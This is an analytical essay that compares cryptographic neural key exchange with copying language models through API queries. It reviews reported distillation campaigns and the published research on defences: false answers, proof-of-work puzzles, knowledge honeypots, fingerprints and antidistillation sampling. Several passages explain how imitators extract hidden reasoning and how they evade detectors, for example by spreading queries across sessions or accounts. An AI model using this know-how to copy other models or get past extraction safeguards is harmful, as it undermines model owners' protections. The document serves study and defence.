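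The reseller's server has a copy of every query and answer. For programming work, these logs can include long chains of reasoning and solutions that a person has checked, which makes them good training data. Qian cites several Chinese developers who say that resellers attract customers with low prices and make their real profit from the logs. A company that bought such logs could train a model on conversations it took no part in.

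How often this happens is unclear. Qian found datasets of Claude's reasoning circulating on Hugging Face with no clear source, but called the systematic collection and sale of logs unverified. *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, a Tom's Hardware news report on Qian's findings, treated the practice as established. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considered purchases of other people's conversations harder to stop than direct attacks.

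An imitator that only listens can't choose its inputs, so the first premise holds. But this matters little if the imitator wants a product to sell, because customers' queries are typical of the tasks the copy will have to perform. For most useful models, random examples of those tasks are enough to learn from. The customers also pay for the queries.

The listener avoids Eve's other difficulties. Alice's weights change while Eve is trying to learn them, but a model's weights stay the same whatever a customer writes, and the log contains the whole answer. The owner also can't design inputs to confuse the listener, because honest customers write them.

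Poor data may be a bigger problem for this kind of imitator. Qian cites an audit by the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute, which found that many of the 17 resellers it examined secretly substituted other models. A model sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% through Google's official API. Someone who buys logs may therefore be training on a weaker model's answers. Careful filtering could remove some of these. In a letter quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that Chinese developers now clean data on a large scale before training.

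A reseller can also stop being passive at any time by adding its own queries to those it forwards. Anthropic reported that one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed an imitator's queries with unrelated customers' requests.

### A partner that adapts

Bob updates his secret weights in step with Alice's. A customer in a long conversation may seem to do something similar, because the customer has private information and adjusts each question to the last answer, while the model's answers depend on everything written so far.

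But the conversation changes only the text that the model works from, not its weights. The customer isn't trying to match those weights either, so the model has no second network to synchronize with. An imitator that opens its own conversation queries the same model.

Ruttor's distinction between batch and online learning shows how much this helps an imitator. In batch learning, the learner has all the examples at once and calculates the weights that fit them best, which works only if the rule behind the examples stays fixed. In online learning, the learner uses one example at a time and can follow a rule that changes. Eve's networks learn online because Alice's weights keep changing, but an imitator can use batch learning. It can store every answer, train on them all repeatedly, and start again if the copy turns out badly, without sending another query.

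Two-way adaptation alone would not protect a model. Ruttor notes that it gives the partners no advantage over a listener when they use simple perceptrons, whose only output is visible to the listener.

### A model that keeps changing

A deployed model is fixed between releases, but owners release new ones often. After an imitator has spent months copying one version, customers may have moved on to the next. Frequent replacement might therefore protect an owner as changing weights protect Alice.

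In the best-documented case, replacing the model hardly slowed the imitator. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers from an older one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model. This is one campaign, as described by the company it targeted. Other reports describe imitators that follow new releases. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) reported that Moonshot used answers from GPT-4o to train Kimi-K2 and answers from the much newer Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the only one that involved its Fable or Mythos models was a case of distillation.

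Change harms Eve because it makes what she has learned out of date, but a new model release makes few of an imitator's stored answers wrong. A correct solution to a mathematics problem stays correct after a better model replaces the one that wrote it, and the imitator can add the better model's answers to its collection. CNAS argues that distilling each new generation of American models lets Chinese developers lock in their gains.

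Alice may also change her weights after any answer, whereas a model can give millions of answers between releases. An owner could in theory change a model's behaviour every few thousand answers, so that old answers became misleading to an imitator, but customers would then have to deal with inconsistent behaviour. Bob doesn't have this problem because his network changes along with Alice's.

Replacing the model works against an imitator that wants fidelity, for example to study the original's mistakes in private. The new model makes different mistakes, so a faithful copy of the old model is less useful for finding the new one's. Replacement matters little to an imitator that wants task accuracy.

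### When the contest ends

Once Alice and Bob's weights match, they stop sending outputs, so Eve has no more examples to learn from. An imitator may face a deadline too, if it wants to release a product before its rivals. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so interrupting the campaign then could have delayed the release.

But an imitator that misses its deadline has a late product, while Eve has nothing. The imitator also decides when to stop collecting. Anthropic found that the operators of these networks replace banned accounts with new ones, so banning an account does not end the campaign. The imitator also keeps the answers it has already collected, and a better training method may later get more out of them.

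The deadline in neural key exchange is also less strict than it looks, because Eve can record the exchange and the encrypted messages that follow, then work on both for years. If an attack has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, and Eve runs it on the recording 10,000 times from different random weights, she has about a 63% chance of finding the key at least once, assuming the runs are independent. She can test each candidate key on the recorded messages. The end of the exchange therefore protects Alice and Bob only if Eve needs the key quickly or if rerunning the attack takes too much computation.

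### What an incomplete copy is worth

Eve needs the exact key. If she has 98% of 300 weights right, six are wrong, and a key computed from them will generally decrypt nothing. With L = 3, there are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose six weights and change their values. An attacker with a lot of computing power could try them all, so weights that are 98% right are a useful step towards the exact key, while weights that are only half right are almost worthless.

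A copied model gains value gradually as it improves. If Eve's network gets stuck at 80% agreement with Alice's, she has failed, but someone copying an image classifier could start from a model of that quality and improve it with other data.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that a developer cannot steal a whole language model through distillation, but can use it to speed up or skip some stages of building its own, often as a source of training data. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the companies involved could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, but could sell similar ones at a lower price (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

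Partial copies may be less valuable than they seem. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios expected distilled models' abilities to be at risk as methods to detect and limit distillation improve. If a company that depends on another's answers lost access to them, its future models could fall behind, but the one it had already trained would still work.

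Experts disagree about how much these companies gain from distillation. The three US agencies called it the core of the companies' development strategy. Five months earlier, Toner thought that one could not tell from public information how much distillation contributed, and that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up. Even on Toner's view, an incomplete copy has some value.

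Alice and Bob succeed if they make a full match by Eve very unlikely. An imitator benefits from each improvement in its copy, even without a full match, so the owner has to make the answers less useful for imitation or limit how many the imitator can collect.

### One bit or a page of text

According to Ruttor and colleagues, the partners in neural key exchange must send each other enough information to match their weights, but too little for Eve to do the same. At one bit per round, Alice sends about 400 bits in a typical exchange with L = 3.

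A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each can carry up to about 17 bits, and a 500-token answer up to about 8,300. Real text is fairly predictable, so it carries much less. But even at one bit per token, that answer would carry 500 bits, more than Alice sends in the whole exchange.

The number of bits matters less than what they leave hidden, and in this respect an API has something in common with a tree parity machine. Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and some owners keep this reasoning from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the hidden reasoning can contain information missing from the final answer and can help others reproduce the model's abilities. An attacker who could see this reasoning would learn more easily, as would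 one who could see the outputs of Alice's hidden units.

OpenAI found a campaign, active from July 2026, that aimed to obtain this reasoning. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models, without breaking into OpenAI's systems or its encryption. Their effort suggests that hiding the reasoning deprives imitators of something valuable, but also that an active attacker can try to get it through ordinary access. In neural key exchange, by contrast, Eve cannot influence what Alice's network sends.

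The final answer is also useful without the reasoning, whereas Alice's bit is useful only as a clue to her weights. An owner could shorten every answer and still give imitators something to train on. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. A grade may contain only a few bits, because the imitator's own model produces the work being graded.

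### Answers that customers pay for

Bob uses Alice's bit only to compare it with his own, and a stranger could use it only to attack the exchange. Customers, however, pay for a model's answers because the answers are useful.

An imitator can learn from many answers that seem useful only to the person who asked. A summary of one company's private contract is of little interest to another company, but a model can still learn how to summarise from a long contract paired with a good summary. It can also learn from corrected code or a reply to a customer's complaint.

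An owner who wants to treat imitators differently from honest customers may struggle to tell them apart. A single prompt from an imitation campaign can look harmless, so Anthropic looks for very large numbers of similar prompts that concentrate on a few valuable skills. But an insurer that uses a model to sort 50,000 claims will also send 50,000 nearly identical prompts about a narrow task. Academics often distil commercial models for research too, according to Toner, and most people in the field accept this. Toner warns that many measures against imitators are likely to flag legitimate activity.

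An honest customer and an imitator may differ only in what they later do with the answers, which the owner can't see. Alice doesn't have to tell Bob and Eve apart, because the same public input affects them differently. Her queries are easier for a network close to hers than for one further away, and Bob's is usually closer. At an API, generally only the imitator is training a network to match the model, and that network gets closer as training goes on. If queries like Alice's had the same effect there, they would favour the imitator's copy.

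### A tutor that asks the questions

On some services, most of the questions come from the model. A model might, for example, teach arithmetic and refuse all other topics. It sets a problem, explains any mistake in the pupil's answer, and chooses the next problem. The owner appears to control the inputs. The pupil also resembles Bob more than an ordinary customer does, because the pupil has hidden knowledge that changes as the tutor and pupil react to each other.

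But the tutor's questions are the model's outputs. The model's inputs are the pupil's answers, which an imitator can choose by posing as a pupil. Suppose the imitator wants to know how the tutor helps children who add fractions by adding the tops together and the bottoms together. When the tutor asks for the sum of 1/3 and 1/4, the imitator answers 2/7. The tutor's explanation and its choice of the next problem are then examples of the skill the imitator wants to copy.

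Suppose a model conducts intake interviews at a clinic by asking 12 yes-or-no questions, choosing each one according to the earlier answers. There are 2¹², or 4,096, ways to answer, so an imitator could record every possible question and result by running 4,096 sessions. With 20 questions there are more than a million ways to answer, but a copy that handles the common ones would be good enough for most patients. If patients can answer in their own words, the imitator can't try every answer and has to train a model that generalises from the sessions it has seen.

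The owner gains some protection by keeping the conversation narrow. If the arithmetic tutor reliably refuses other subjects, an imitator can't use it to copy the underlying model's programming skills, but could still copy its tutoring. This protection comes from selling a more limited product, not from Alice's method of correlating inputs with hidden weights.

Imitators appear to want conversational skills. The US agencies list coaching among the abilities that DeepSeek copied, and customer-service dialogue among those that Alibaba copied. (The agencies' dates for DeepSeek are unreliable, since they say it used Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, a few months before that model's release.) Anthropic also found that some imitators collect tasks for training their own models with reinforcement learning, so a tutor's problems could be useful to them even without its explanations.

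The owner could go further and have the tutor choose problems that reveal as little as possible about how it teaches. But a pupil who misunderstands denominators needs to practise with them, and the tutor's response to that misunderstanding is what an imitator would most like to see. If the tutor avoids denominators, it hides its method and the pupil learns less. In neural key exchange, Alice can choose inputs for secrecy because Bob only needs to learn from them how to match her weights.

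## Defences that limit, price or steer the questions

Customers of an API have to write their own queries, but the operator can still influence which queries are worth sending. It can answer some of them falsely, make the customer's computer do extra work before it gets an answer, or add hints that change what an imitator asks next. It can also wait until a suspected copy appears and then query it. Researchers have built and tested defences of all four kinds.

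### False answers to unusual inputs

Imitators often lack realistic inputs. Someone who wants to copy a classifier of dog breeds but has few pictures of dogs can send it pictures of cats and train on whatever breeds it returns. Such inputs are out of distribution, meaning they differ from the model's training data and from what honest customers send. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) observed in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* that the attacks they examined relied on such inputs. Their defence, adaptive misinformation, gives true answers to inputs that look like expected use and false answers to the rest.

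The detector is the model's own confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to every possible label, and the largest of these, y_max, tends to be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi widened this difference by also training the model on unrelated images, for which it had to spread its probability evenly over the labels. They then trained a second network to give wrong answers. The customer receives a mixture of the two networks' predictions:

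answer = (1 − α) × true prediction + α × false prediction

α = 1 / (1 + e^(ν(y_max − τ)))

The owner sets the threshold τ. Kariyappa and Qureshi set ν to 1,000, so the mixture changes sharply at τ. If τ is 0.9, an input with a y_max of 0.91 gets an answer with less than 0.01% misinformation, while one with a y_max of 0.89 gets an answer that is almost all misinformation.

In one test, the attacker sent 50,000 general photographs to a classifier of 17 kinds of flower. The resulting copy classified 14.3% of test images correctly. When the classifier used an earlier defence, which distorts the answers to all inputs, the copy classified 63.6% correctly.

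Both figures come from settings at which the defended model answered honest customers correctly about 91% of the time, down from 98.2% for the original model. Kariyappa and Qureshi report that milder settings reduced accuracy for honest customers by less than half a percentage point and the copy's accuracy by up to 40%.

The average understates the harm to some customers. The errors fall on people with unusual inputs, such as a badly lit photograph or a rare variety, who get no warning that the answer is false. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggested adjusting the confidence values so that an imitator could not tell true answers from false ones. That would also keep honest customers from noticing the false ones.

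Adaptive misinformation is now mainly of historical interest, because it assumes that imitators have little realistic data, and that assumption did not hold for long. Kariyappa and Qureshi, who designed it, wrote in 2019 that existing attacks "invariably" used out-of-distribution inputs. But the imitator in tests by Jagielski and colleagues, also from 2019, had realistic photographs of house numbers, so an owner using adaptive misinformation would have answered most of its queries truthfully.

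Later work improved the defence without removing this gap. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) criticises existing defences for requiring a lot of computation and exploiting particular limitations of the attacks. *MisGUIDE* (2024) reports better protection than adaptive misinformation. Against one attack, it reduced the copies' accuracy from 88.4% to 22.5%, but that attack uses no real data, so its queries should be among the easiest to recognise.

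*D-ADD* (2025) judges a window of several queries together and tests the defence against an attacker who mixes some realistic images with unrelated ones. The unrelated images improved the attacker's copy when there was no defence, but with D-ADD they made it worse than a copy trained on the realistic images alone. The defence therefore succeeds by the test's own criterion, which is that the attacker no longer gains from unrelated images. But an imitator can respond by sending only realistic images, so the defence is weakest against imitators who have plenty of them.

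Unusual inputs are harder to define for language models. Customers of a general assistant send contracts, poems, code and school exercises, so nearly anything a person might write is expected use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes extraction queries to language models as individually plausible, so its detector looks for a pattern that builds up over many requests.

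In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this detector and two older ones on batches of 50 queries. Two of the three detected an attack that builds its questions from templates and earlier answers. When the attacker drew questions from a fixed collection of public datasets, the detectors could hardly tell them from ordinary traffic.

### A puzzle before each answer

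*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that leaves the answers unchanged but requires users to do more computation to obtain some of them. Each batch of queries goes through four steps.

1. The customer sends the queries.
2. The server estimates how much information the answers would reveal and adds this to the account's running total.
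3. The server compares the total with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries. The larger the difference, the harder the puzzle it sends.
4. The customer's computer solves the puzzle, the server checks the solution, and the customer receives the true answers.

The puzzle is a version of Hashcash, a scheme first used to stop people from flooding a service with requests. The server sends a string of characters, and the customer's computer has to find an ending for it that makes a hash function return a number starting with k zeros in binary. A hash function scrambles its input in a fixed but unpredictable way, so the only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average. The server can check a solution with a single calculation. Each additional zero doubles the customer's work, so the server can adjust the difficulty by changing k.

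To estimate what a query reveals, the owner trains many extra networks on its data and lets them vote on the query's label. If nearly all of them agree, the answer reveals little about the training data. If they are divided, it reveals more. Suppose 250 networks vote and only two labels get any votes. The estimate uses the probability that random noise added to the votes would change the winner:

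P(winner changes) = ½ × erfc(lead / 2σ)

Here erfc is 1 minus the error function, and σ is the size of the noise, which was 10 in two of the experiments. With σ at 10, the probability is practically zero for a vote of 240 to 10 and about 24% for a vote of 130 to 120. Divided votes are typical of inputs near a decision boundary and of inputs unlike anything in the training data. The puzzles are therefore hardest for the kinds of query that can often help a learner most.

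The table gives the results for the photographs of house numbers. The original model was right on 96.2% of test images.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 24,000 | 833 | 859 | 95.6% |
| Imitator with realistic images | 8,000 | 278 | 286 | 97.2% |
| Imitator with unrelated photographs | 24,000 | 833 | 33,413 | 92.5% |
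| Imitator with synthetic images | 2,000,000 | 68,355 | 330,769 | 95.3% |

An imitator with unrelated photographs needed 40 times as long, about nine hours instead of 14 minutes. The same method took roughly 290 times as long on handwritten digits and 160 times as long on small colour photographs. Ordinary customers waited 3% longer for the house numbers, 14% longer for the digits and 23% longer for the colour photographs. Dziedzic and colleagues had allowed for up to twice the original time.

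The slowdown is large only for imitators whose images differ from customers' images. The imitator with realistic images also had unlabelled ones to train on, made the best copy in the table and was delayed by about eight seconds. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledged that realistic data is valuable to an imitator, but noted that it may be hard to collect.

Dziedzic and colleagues define an ordinary customer as someone who sends randomly chosen realistic images. A copy they trained on the answers such a customer receives was nearly as accurate as the original (first row of the table). A customer who behaves as the owner expects therefore receives enough information to copy this model. The puzzles can't make such an imitator do more computation without making honest customers do more too.

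Dziedzic and colleagues also tested the defence against attackers who knew about it. One chose the queries on which the model was most certain, because these required the least computation, but this usually made the copy worse. Another knew in advance exactly how much computation each query would require but saved little, because realistic images all required about the same amount. These results show that an imitator cannot easily do less computation than an ordinary customer, but it has little reason to try if ordinary customers already do little.

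An imitator with unrelated images has a better reason to get around the puzzles, and could try spreading its queries over many accounts. Each account's puzzle difficulty depends on its running total and rises exponentially with the excess, so many small totals should take much less computation than one large total. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested setting the difficulty for each query separately, whichever account sends it, but left testing this to future work.

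Hardware creates another inequality, because a company with fast processors solves the puzzles sooner than a customer with an old computer. Even the attack with unrelated images that required the most computation, 30,000 queries to the classifier of colour photographs, took only about a day. The puzzles also waste electricity. Dziedzic and colleagues mention an alternative in which a secure processor proves that it has waited a set time without doing any work.

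The method would be hard to transfer to a large language model. The owner needs 50 to 250 extra networks for the vote, which is practical for small image classifiers but not for a model that costs millions of dollars to train. The networks also vote on a fixed list of labels, while a language model can answer the same question correctly in many ways. The owner would need another way to estimate how much an answer reveals.

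Of these defences, a puzzle is most like the challenge sent to an identification device. The operator sends the client an input and withholds the model's answer until the client responds correctly. But the puzzle is unrelated to the model's weights, and anyone with a computer can solve it. Hashcash favours whoever has the fastest hardware, unlike Alice's queries, which favour a network already close to hers.

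### Leads towards useless knowledge

Some imitators of language models base each question on the previous answer. If an answer about a disease mentions a drug, the imitator's software then asks about the drug. This explores a subject efficiently, but it also gives the model's owner some influence over the questions.

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) used this influence to build a trap they call a knowledge honeypot. They collected 1,500 true but nearly useless topics in each of medicine, finance and law. The medical topics included obsolete ideas such as humoral pathology, the theory that diseases come from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They kept a topic only if training a small model on it hardly changed the model's score on tests in that field. They then linked the topics so that the answer about each one mentions three others, and none leads back to useful knowledge.

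The operator gives each query a suspicion score. Once the score passes a threshold, the operator gives its normal answer plus a sentence that mentions one of the useless topics. If the imitator asks about that topic, the answer comes from the honeypot and suggests more such topics. The operator never refuses a query or gives a false answer. Preparing the medical topics took less than three hours and cost under five dollars in API fees.

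The main test used GPT-4.1 as the original and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the copy, with 500 queries per copy. Dai and Dong measured agreement, the share of test questions on which the copy gave the same answer as the original.

| Defence | Agreement on MedQA (medicine) | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 44.0% |
| Distorted outputs | 58.1% | 42.6% |
| Watermarked outputs | 60.4% | 43.1% |
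| Detection of suspicious queries | 61.8% | 43.6% |
| Earlier honeypot that alters the model | 59.7% | 42.4% |
| Knowledge honeypot | 54.1% | 37.8% |

The copy's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, also fell, from 58.3% to 50.1%. GPT-4.1 itself scored 78.0%.

In a test on MedQA, the honeypot drew about three-quarters of the imitator's queries, but the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell by only about eight percentage points. The remaining queries and the Llama model's earlier training were enough to produce most of that agreement. With the honeypot in place, the imitator reached 57.2% agreement using 1,000 queries, compared with 62.3% using 500 queries and no defence. The honeypot therefore more than doubled the number of queries needed to reach 57.2%. Its benefit shrank at 2,000 queries because the imitator had begun to exhaust the useless topics.

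### The cost to curious customers

Dai and Dong report that the trap had no effect on honest customers. None of 8,242 ordinary test questions triggered it, and neither did any of 500 simulated sessions of 50 questions each. However, these results follow almost automatically from how they calculate the suspicion score:

- every query starts with 0.20;
- a query of at least eight tokens adds 0.15;
- words such as "define" or "explain" add another 0.15;
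- the number of queries in the session adds up to 0.35, at a rate of 0.07 per 50 queries.

The trap activates at a score of 0.6. Dai and Dong point out that a customer who sends 50 queries cannot score more than 0.57. But the same limit applies to an imitator's first 50 queries, and they report that the trap usually activated at the fifth query. They also report an average score of 0.86 for imitators, although the terms in their formula add up to at most 0.85. The published formula therefore cannot be exactly the one that produced the results.

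Under the formula, a long question containing the word "explain" triggers the trap from about the 72nd query of a session, whether an imitator or a student sends it. Dai and Dong report no false alarms, even for simulated students who ask 100 questions in a row before an exam. A test on real customers' sessions would be more convincing. A false alarm does limited harm because the customer still gets the normal answer, followed by a true but irrelevant remark.

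### Imitators with a fixed list of questions

The honeypot depends on imitators following its suggestions. Dai and Dong tested this on MedQA with imitators that chose their questions in other ways. When the imitator fixed its list of questions in advance, the honeypot reduced agreement by 2.7 percentage points. When the imitator sent questions that resembled the test questions, the reduction was 0.9 points with a standard deviation of 1.1, so the honeypot may have had no effect in that case.

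An imitator caught in the honeypot would not necessarily do better by switching to a fixed list of questions. In a related comparison, an imitator that chose its questions at random reached only 47.2% agreement with no defence in place, while one that followed up on earlier answers reached 54.1% even inside the honeypot.

Liu and colleagues got a different result with no defence in place. They compared the same kind of follow-up attack with a fixed collection of questions from public datasets, using 1,000 queries for each. The copy made from the fixed collection averaged 61.1% on six general tests, compared with 59.1% for the one made with follow-up questions. Their models and tests differed from Dai and Dong's, so the figures do not contradict each other. An imitator apparently needs follow-up questions only when it lacks a suitable collection.

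Such collections are easy to find for mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The honeypot also does not affect the questions in a reseller's logs. It is most useful for specialised fields where good questions are scarce.

An imitator that follows up on answers can still weaken the trap by splitting its queries across sessions, because the suspicion score resets in each one. With 20 sessions of 25 queries each, the trap reduced agreement by only 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4. Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion over a whole account, but this would help less against the campaigns that Anthropic described, which used thousands of fraudulent accounts.

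### Querying a suspected copy

Once a suspected copy is on the market, the owner can send it queries and compare its answers with the original's. Researchers call a set of such queries, together with the original's answers, a fingerprint. This method does not affect honest customers, because the owner does not change its model or the answers it sells.

Most possible queries are poor evidence of copying. All good classifiers give the same label to a clear picture of a cat, so agreement on it proves nothing. An input exactly on the original's decision boundary is also unreliable, because even a tiny change to a copy can make it label the input differently. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) therefore uses inputs near the boundary but not on it. A slightly modified copy should still agree with the original on these inputs, while an unrelated model, whose boundary is elsewhere, should often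 disagree.

Their method starts from an image and changes it step by step until one chosen label scores about k higher than another, with all other labels scoring lower still. A larger k makes the fingerprint more robust to changes in the copy, but also makes unrelated models more likely to agree by chance. Alice faces a similar choice when she sets the size of her local field, H.

Cao and colleagues tested fingerprints of 100 inputs each. They made copies by further training, partially retraining or compressing the original network. The table shows how often the suspect networks gave the same labels as the original.

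| Images | Modified copies | Unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71–100% | 0–9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99–100% | 0–2% |
| ImageNet | 90–100% | 0–1% |

For the two CIFAR datasets, the unrelated models included 50 networks with the same architecture and training data as the original but different random starting weights. They were about as accurate as the original, but their boundaries differed enough for them to be distinguished from it using the fingerprint.

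That is encouraging if someone has stolen the owner's weights, but less so if someone has imitated the model through an API. An imitator also trains a network from different starting weights, so its boundary may differ from the original's even if the two models agree on nearly all ordinary inputs. Cao and colleagues did not test copies made by extraction, and they named distillation as a possible way to evade the fingerprint.

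*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) applies the same idea to language models. It constructs prompts for which the original model gives one first token a slightly higher probability than another, and all other tokens much lower probabilities. The method is meant to identify models built on the original's weights. A student that started from its own weights and learned from the original's answers is harder to recognise.

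*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests for such students directly. Its method, DistillTrace, is for language models that also accept images. It checks whether a suspect model resembles the original more closely than independent reference models do. With the threshold set so that 1% of innocent models are wrongly flagged, the paper reports that DistillTrace detected between 27% and 33% of distilled models, depending on the number of reference models. Changing the suspect's sampling settings, such as how much randomness it uses in choosing words, lowered the detection rate.

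If an owner used this test at its higher detection rate on 100 models, five of them copies, the owner would expect to catch one or two copies and falsely accuse about one developer. A positive result might justify an investigation, but would be weak evidence by itself.

The task is easier if the owner already knows that a model is a copy and only needs to identify its teacher. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 19 students in which guessing would have picked the right teacher a quarter of the time. The method did better than guessing for every student, and each result had a probability below 10⁻⁷⁰ of occurring by chance. These results show that students carry a trace of their teacher, but not how often the method would wrongly label a model as a copy when none of the candidates was its teacher.

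Results also depend on how the imitator collected and used the answers. Liu and colleagues tested DuFFin, a fingerprint for language models, with 508 questions. It worked for a copy made with follow-up questions but not for copies made from the fixed collection, so it did not reliably rank extracted copies above unrelated models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites a broader comparison in which fingerprints that use only a model's answers were less reliable than those that inspect its weights. An owner can usually inspect a rival's weights only if the rival publishes them.

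A fingerprint can discourage copying if imitators expect the owner to detect the copy and act, but it does not make the copy slower or more expensive to build. It also does not help if the imitator keeps the copy private, as Dziedzic and colleagues point out, because the owner then cannot query it.

### How much of Alice's advantage each defence restores

All four defences try to restore the first condition of neural key exchange, that the attacker does not choose the inputs.

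Adaptive misinformation partly restores the owner's control over which queries an imitator can learn from when the model is a narrow classifier. The imitator can still send any input, but it learns only from realistic ones, so it has something closer to random examples than to membership queries. Those examples are still enough to copy most useful models. For general language models, so many inputs are realistic that hardly any restriction remains.

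Proof of work lets the imitator choose the queries but requires much more computation for unusual inputs, the same ones that adaptive misinformation answers falsely. Realistic inputs require only the ordinary amount.

The honeypot lets the operator influence the imitator's next query, but only while the imitator uses earlier answers to choose its queries. Unlike Bob, who benefits from reacting to Alice, the imitator loses by reacting to the operator, and it can stop whenever it has its own list of queries. The operator also restores another condition of neural key exchange, that answers should be of little use to a stranger, but only for the queries it diverts to the honeypot.

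Fingerprinting lets the owner choose every input, but the owner sends those inputs to the finished copy, which is too late to slow its training.

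## Defences that change or hide the answers, and what operators report

An API's operator controls the answers to the questions its customers choose. It can alter an answer so that an imitator learns less from it, or leave out the part an imitator would learn the most from. Researchers have tested both methods, and the large AI companies already hide some of what their models write.

### Answers that make a student worse

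A language model writes one token at a time, picking each at random according to the probabilities it calculates for every token in its vocabulary. Several tokens would often do equally well, so the operator has some freedom to choose among them. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, used this freedom to favour tokens that make a student worse at a chosen task when it trains on them.

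The operator doesn't know what network the imitator is training, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It first calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would most reduce its performance on the task, for example solving mathematics problems. It then makes one version of the proxy with this change, which is slightly worse at the task, and another with the opposite change, which is slightly better. The operator then repeats three steps for every token of an answer.

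1. It calculates the teacher's usual probability for each candidate token.
2. It calculates the probability of each candidate under the worse and the better proxy.
3. It raises the teacher's probability for tokens that the worse proxy favours, lowers it for tokens that the better proxy favours, and picks a token.

In symbols:

Δ = (log p_worse − log p_better) / 2ε

adjusted probability ∝ exp( log p_teacher / τ + λΔ )

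Here ε is the size of the change to the proxy's weights, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The operator sets the strength of the defence with λ, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling.

Suppose the teacher would write "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time, and τ is 1. If λΔ is −0.3 for "so" and +0.5 for "thus", the probabilities become about 40% for "so" and 60% for "thus". Both words fit, so the answer is just as useful to the customer.

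Training the proxy on every candidate token to measure the harm would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues avoided this with a symmetry from calculus. For small changes, the harm that training on a token does to the proxy's performance is proportional to how much that token's log probability rises when the operator makes the proxy worse. The operator can therefore estimate the harm for every token in the vocabulary at once by comparing the proxy's log probabilities before and after making it worse.

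In neural key exchange terms, the operator tries to make each answer cause a repulsive step in the imitator's network. Alice causes such steps by choosing the inputs, and her queries mostly push away networks that differ from hers. Antidistillation sampling changes the outputs instead, and it pushes away any student that responds to training as the proxy does, however similar that student already is to the teacher.

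Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter models from two different families as the proxy and the student. In one comparison, the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a 4% reduction in the teacher's accuracy lowered the student's from 52% to as low as 40%. Making the teacher's answers more random hardly affected the student, even when it reduced the teacher's accuracy by the same amount.

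A drop in accuracy from 90% to 89% still gives customers a tenth more wrong answers. The defence also roughly doubled the computation per answer, because the proxy was about half the teacher's size and had to run twice for every token. A smaller proxy would add less computation.

The operator also has to decide in advance which task to protect. Savani and colleagues measured the damage on the same kinds of problem they had used to calculate the harmful direction, so their results don't show how well the defence would protect a general assistant from an imitator trying to learn a different skill.

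### Weaker effects in a wider test

Liu and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling in their benchmark of six attacks and ten defences, using a 72-billion-parameter teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student and 1,000 queries per copy. They also tested two defences with the same aim. DOGe uses extra training to make answers harder to learn from, and Trace Rewriting has a model rewrite each complete answer before the customer receives it.

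The table shows the copies' average accuracy on six general tests, in per cent.

| How the imitator made the copy | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on answers to a fixed list of questions | 57.6 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| Trained on answers to follow-up questions | 63.3 | 59.8 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Trained to prefer the teacher's answers to its own | 57.7 | 58.3 | 57.5 | 57.1 |

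The largest reduction was 3.5 percentage points, and two of the nine defended copies did slightly better than the undefended ones. Liu and colleagues used fixed random seeds and did not repeat the training, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance. They measured the effect on the copies but not on the teacher's accuracy.

The results may differ from the original ones because the questions were different. In the original experiments, the student learned from worked solutions to the kinds of problem that Savani and colleagues then tested it on. In the benchmark, 80% of the shared question pool came from ordinary chatbot conversations, which teach a student less about school science or arithmetic.

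Another result in the benchmark supports this explanation. With a different pair of models, a copy trained on 100 answers from the fixed list averaged 60.7%, and one trained on 10,000 averaged 60.5%. Since a hundred times as many answers did not raise the score, it probably depends mostly on what the student could do before training, so a defence can do little to lower it. A limit on the number of queries would have been just as ineffective here.

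### What simpler changes cost customers

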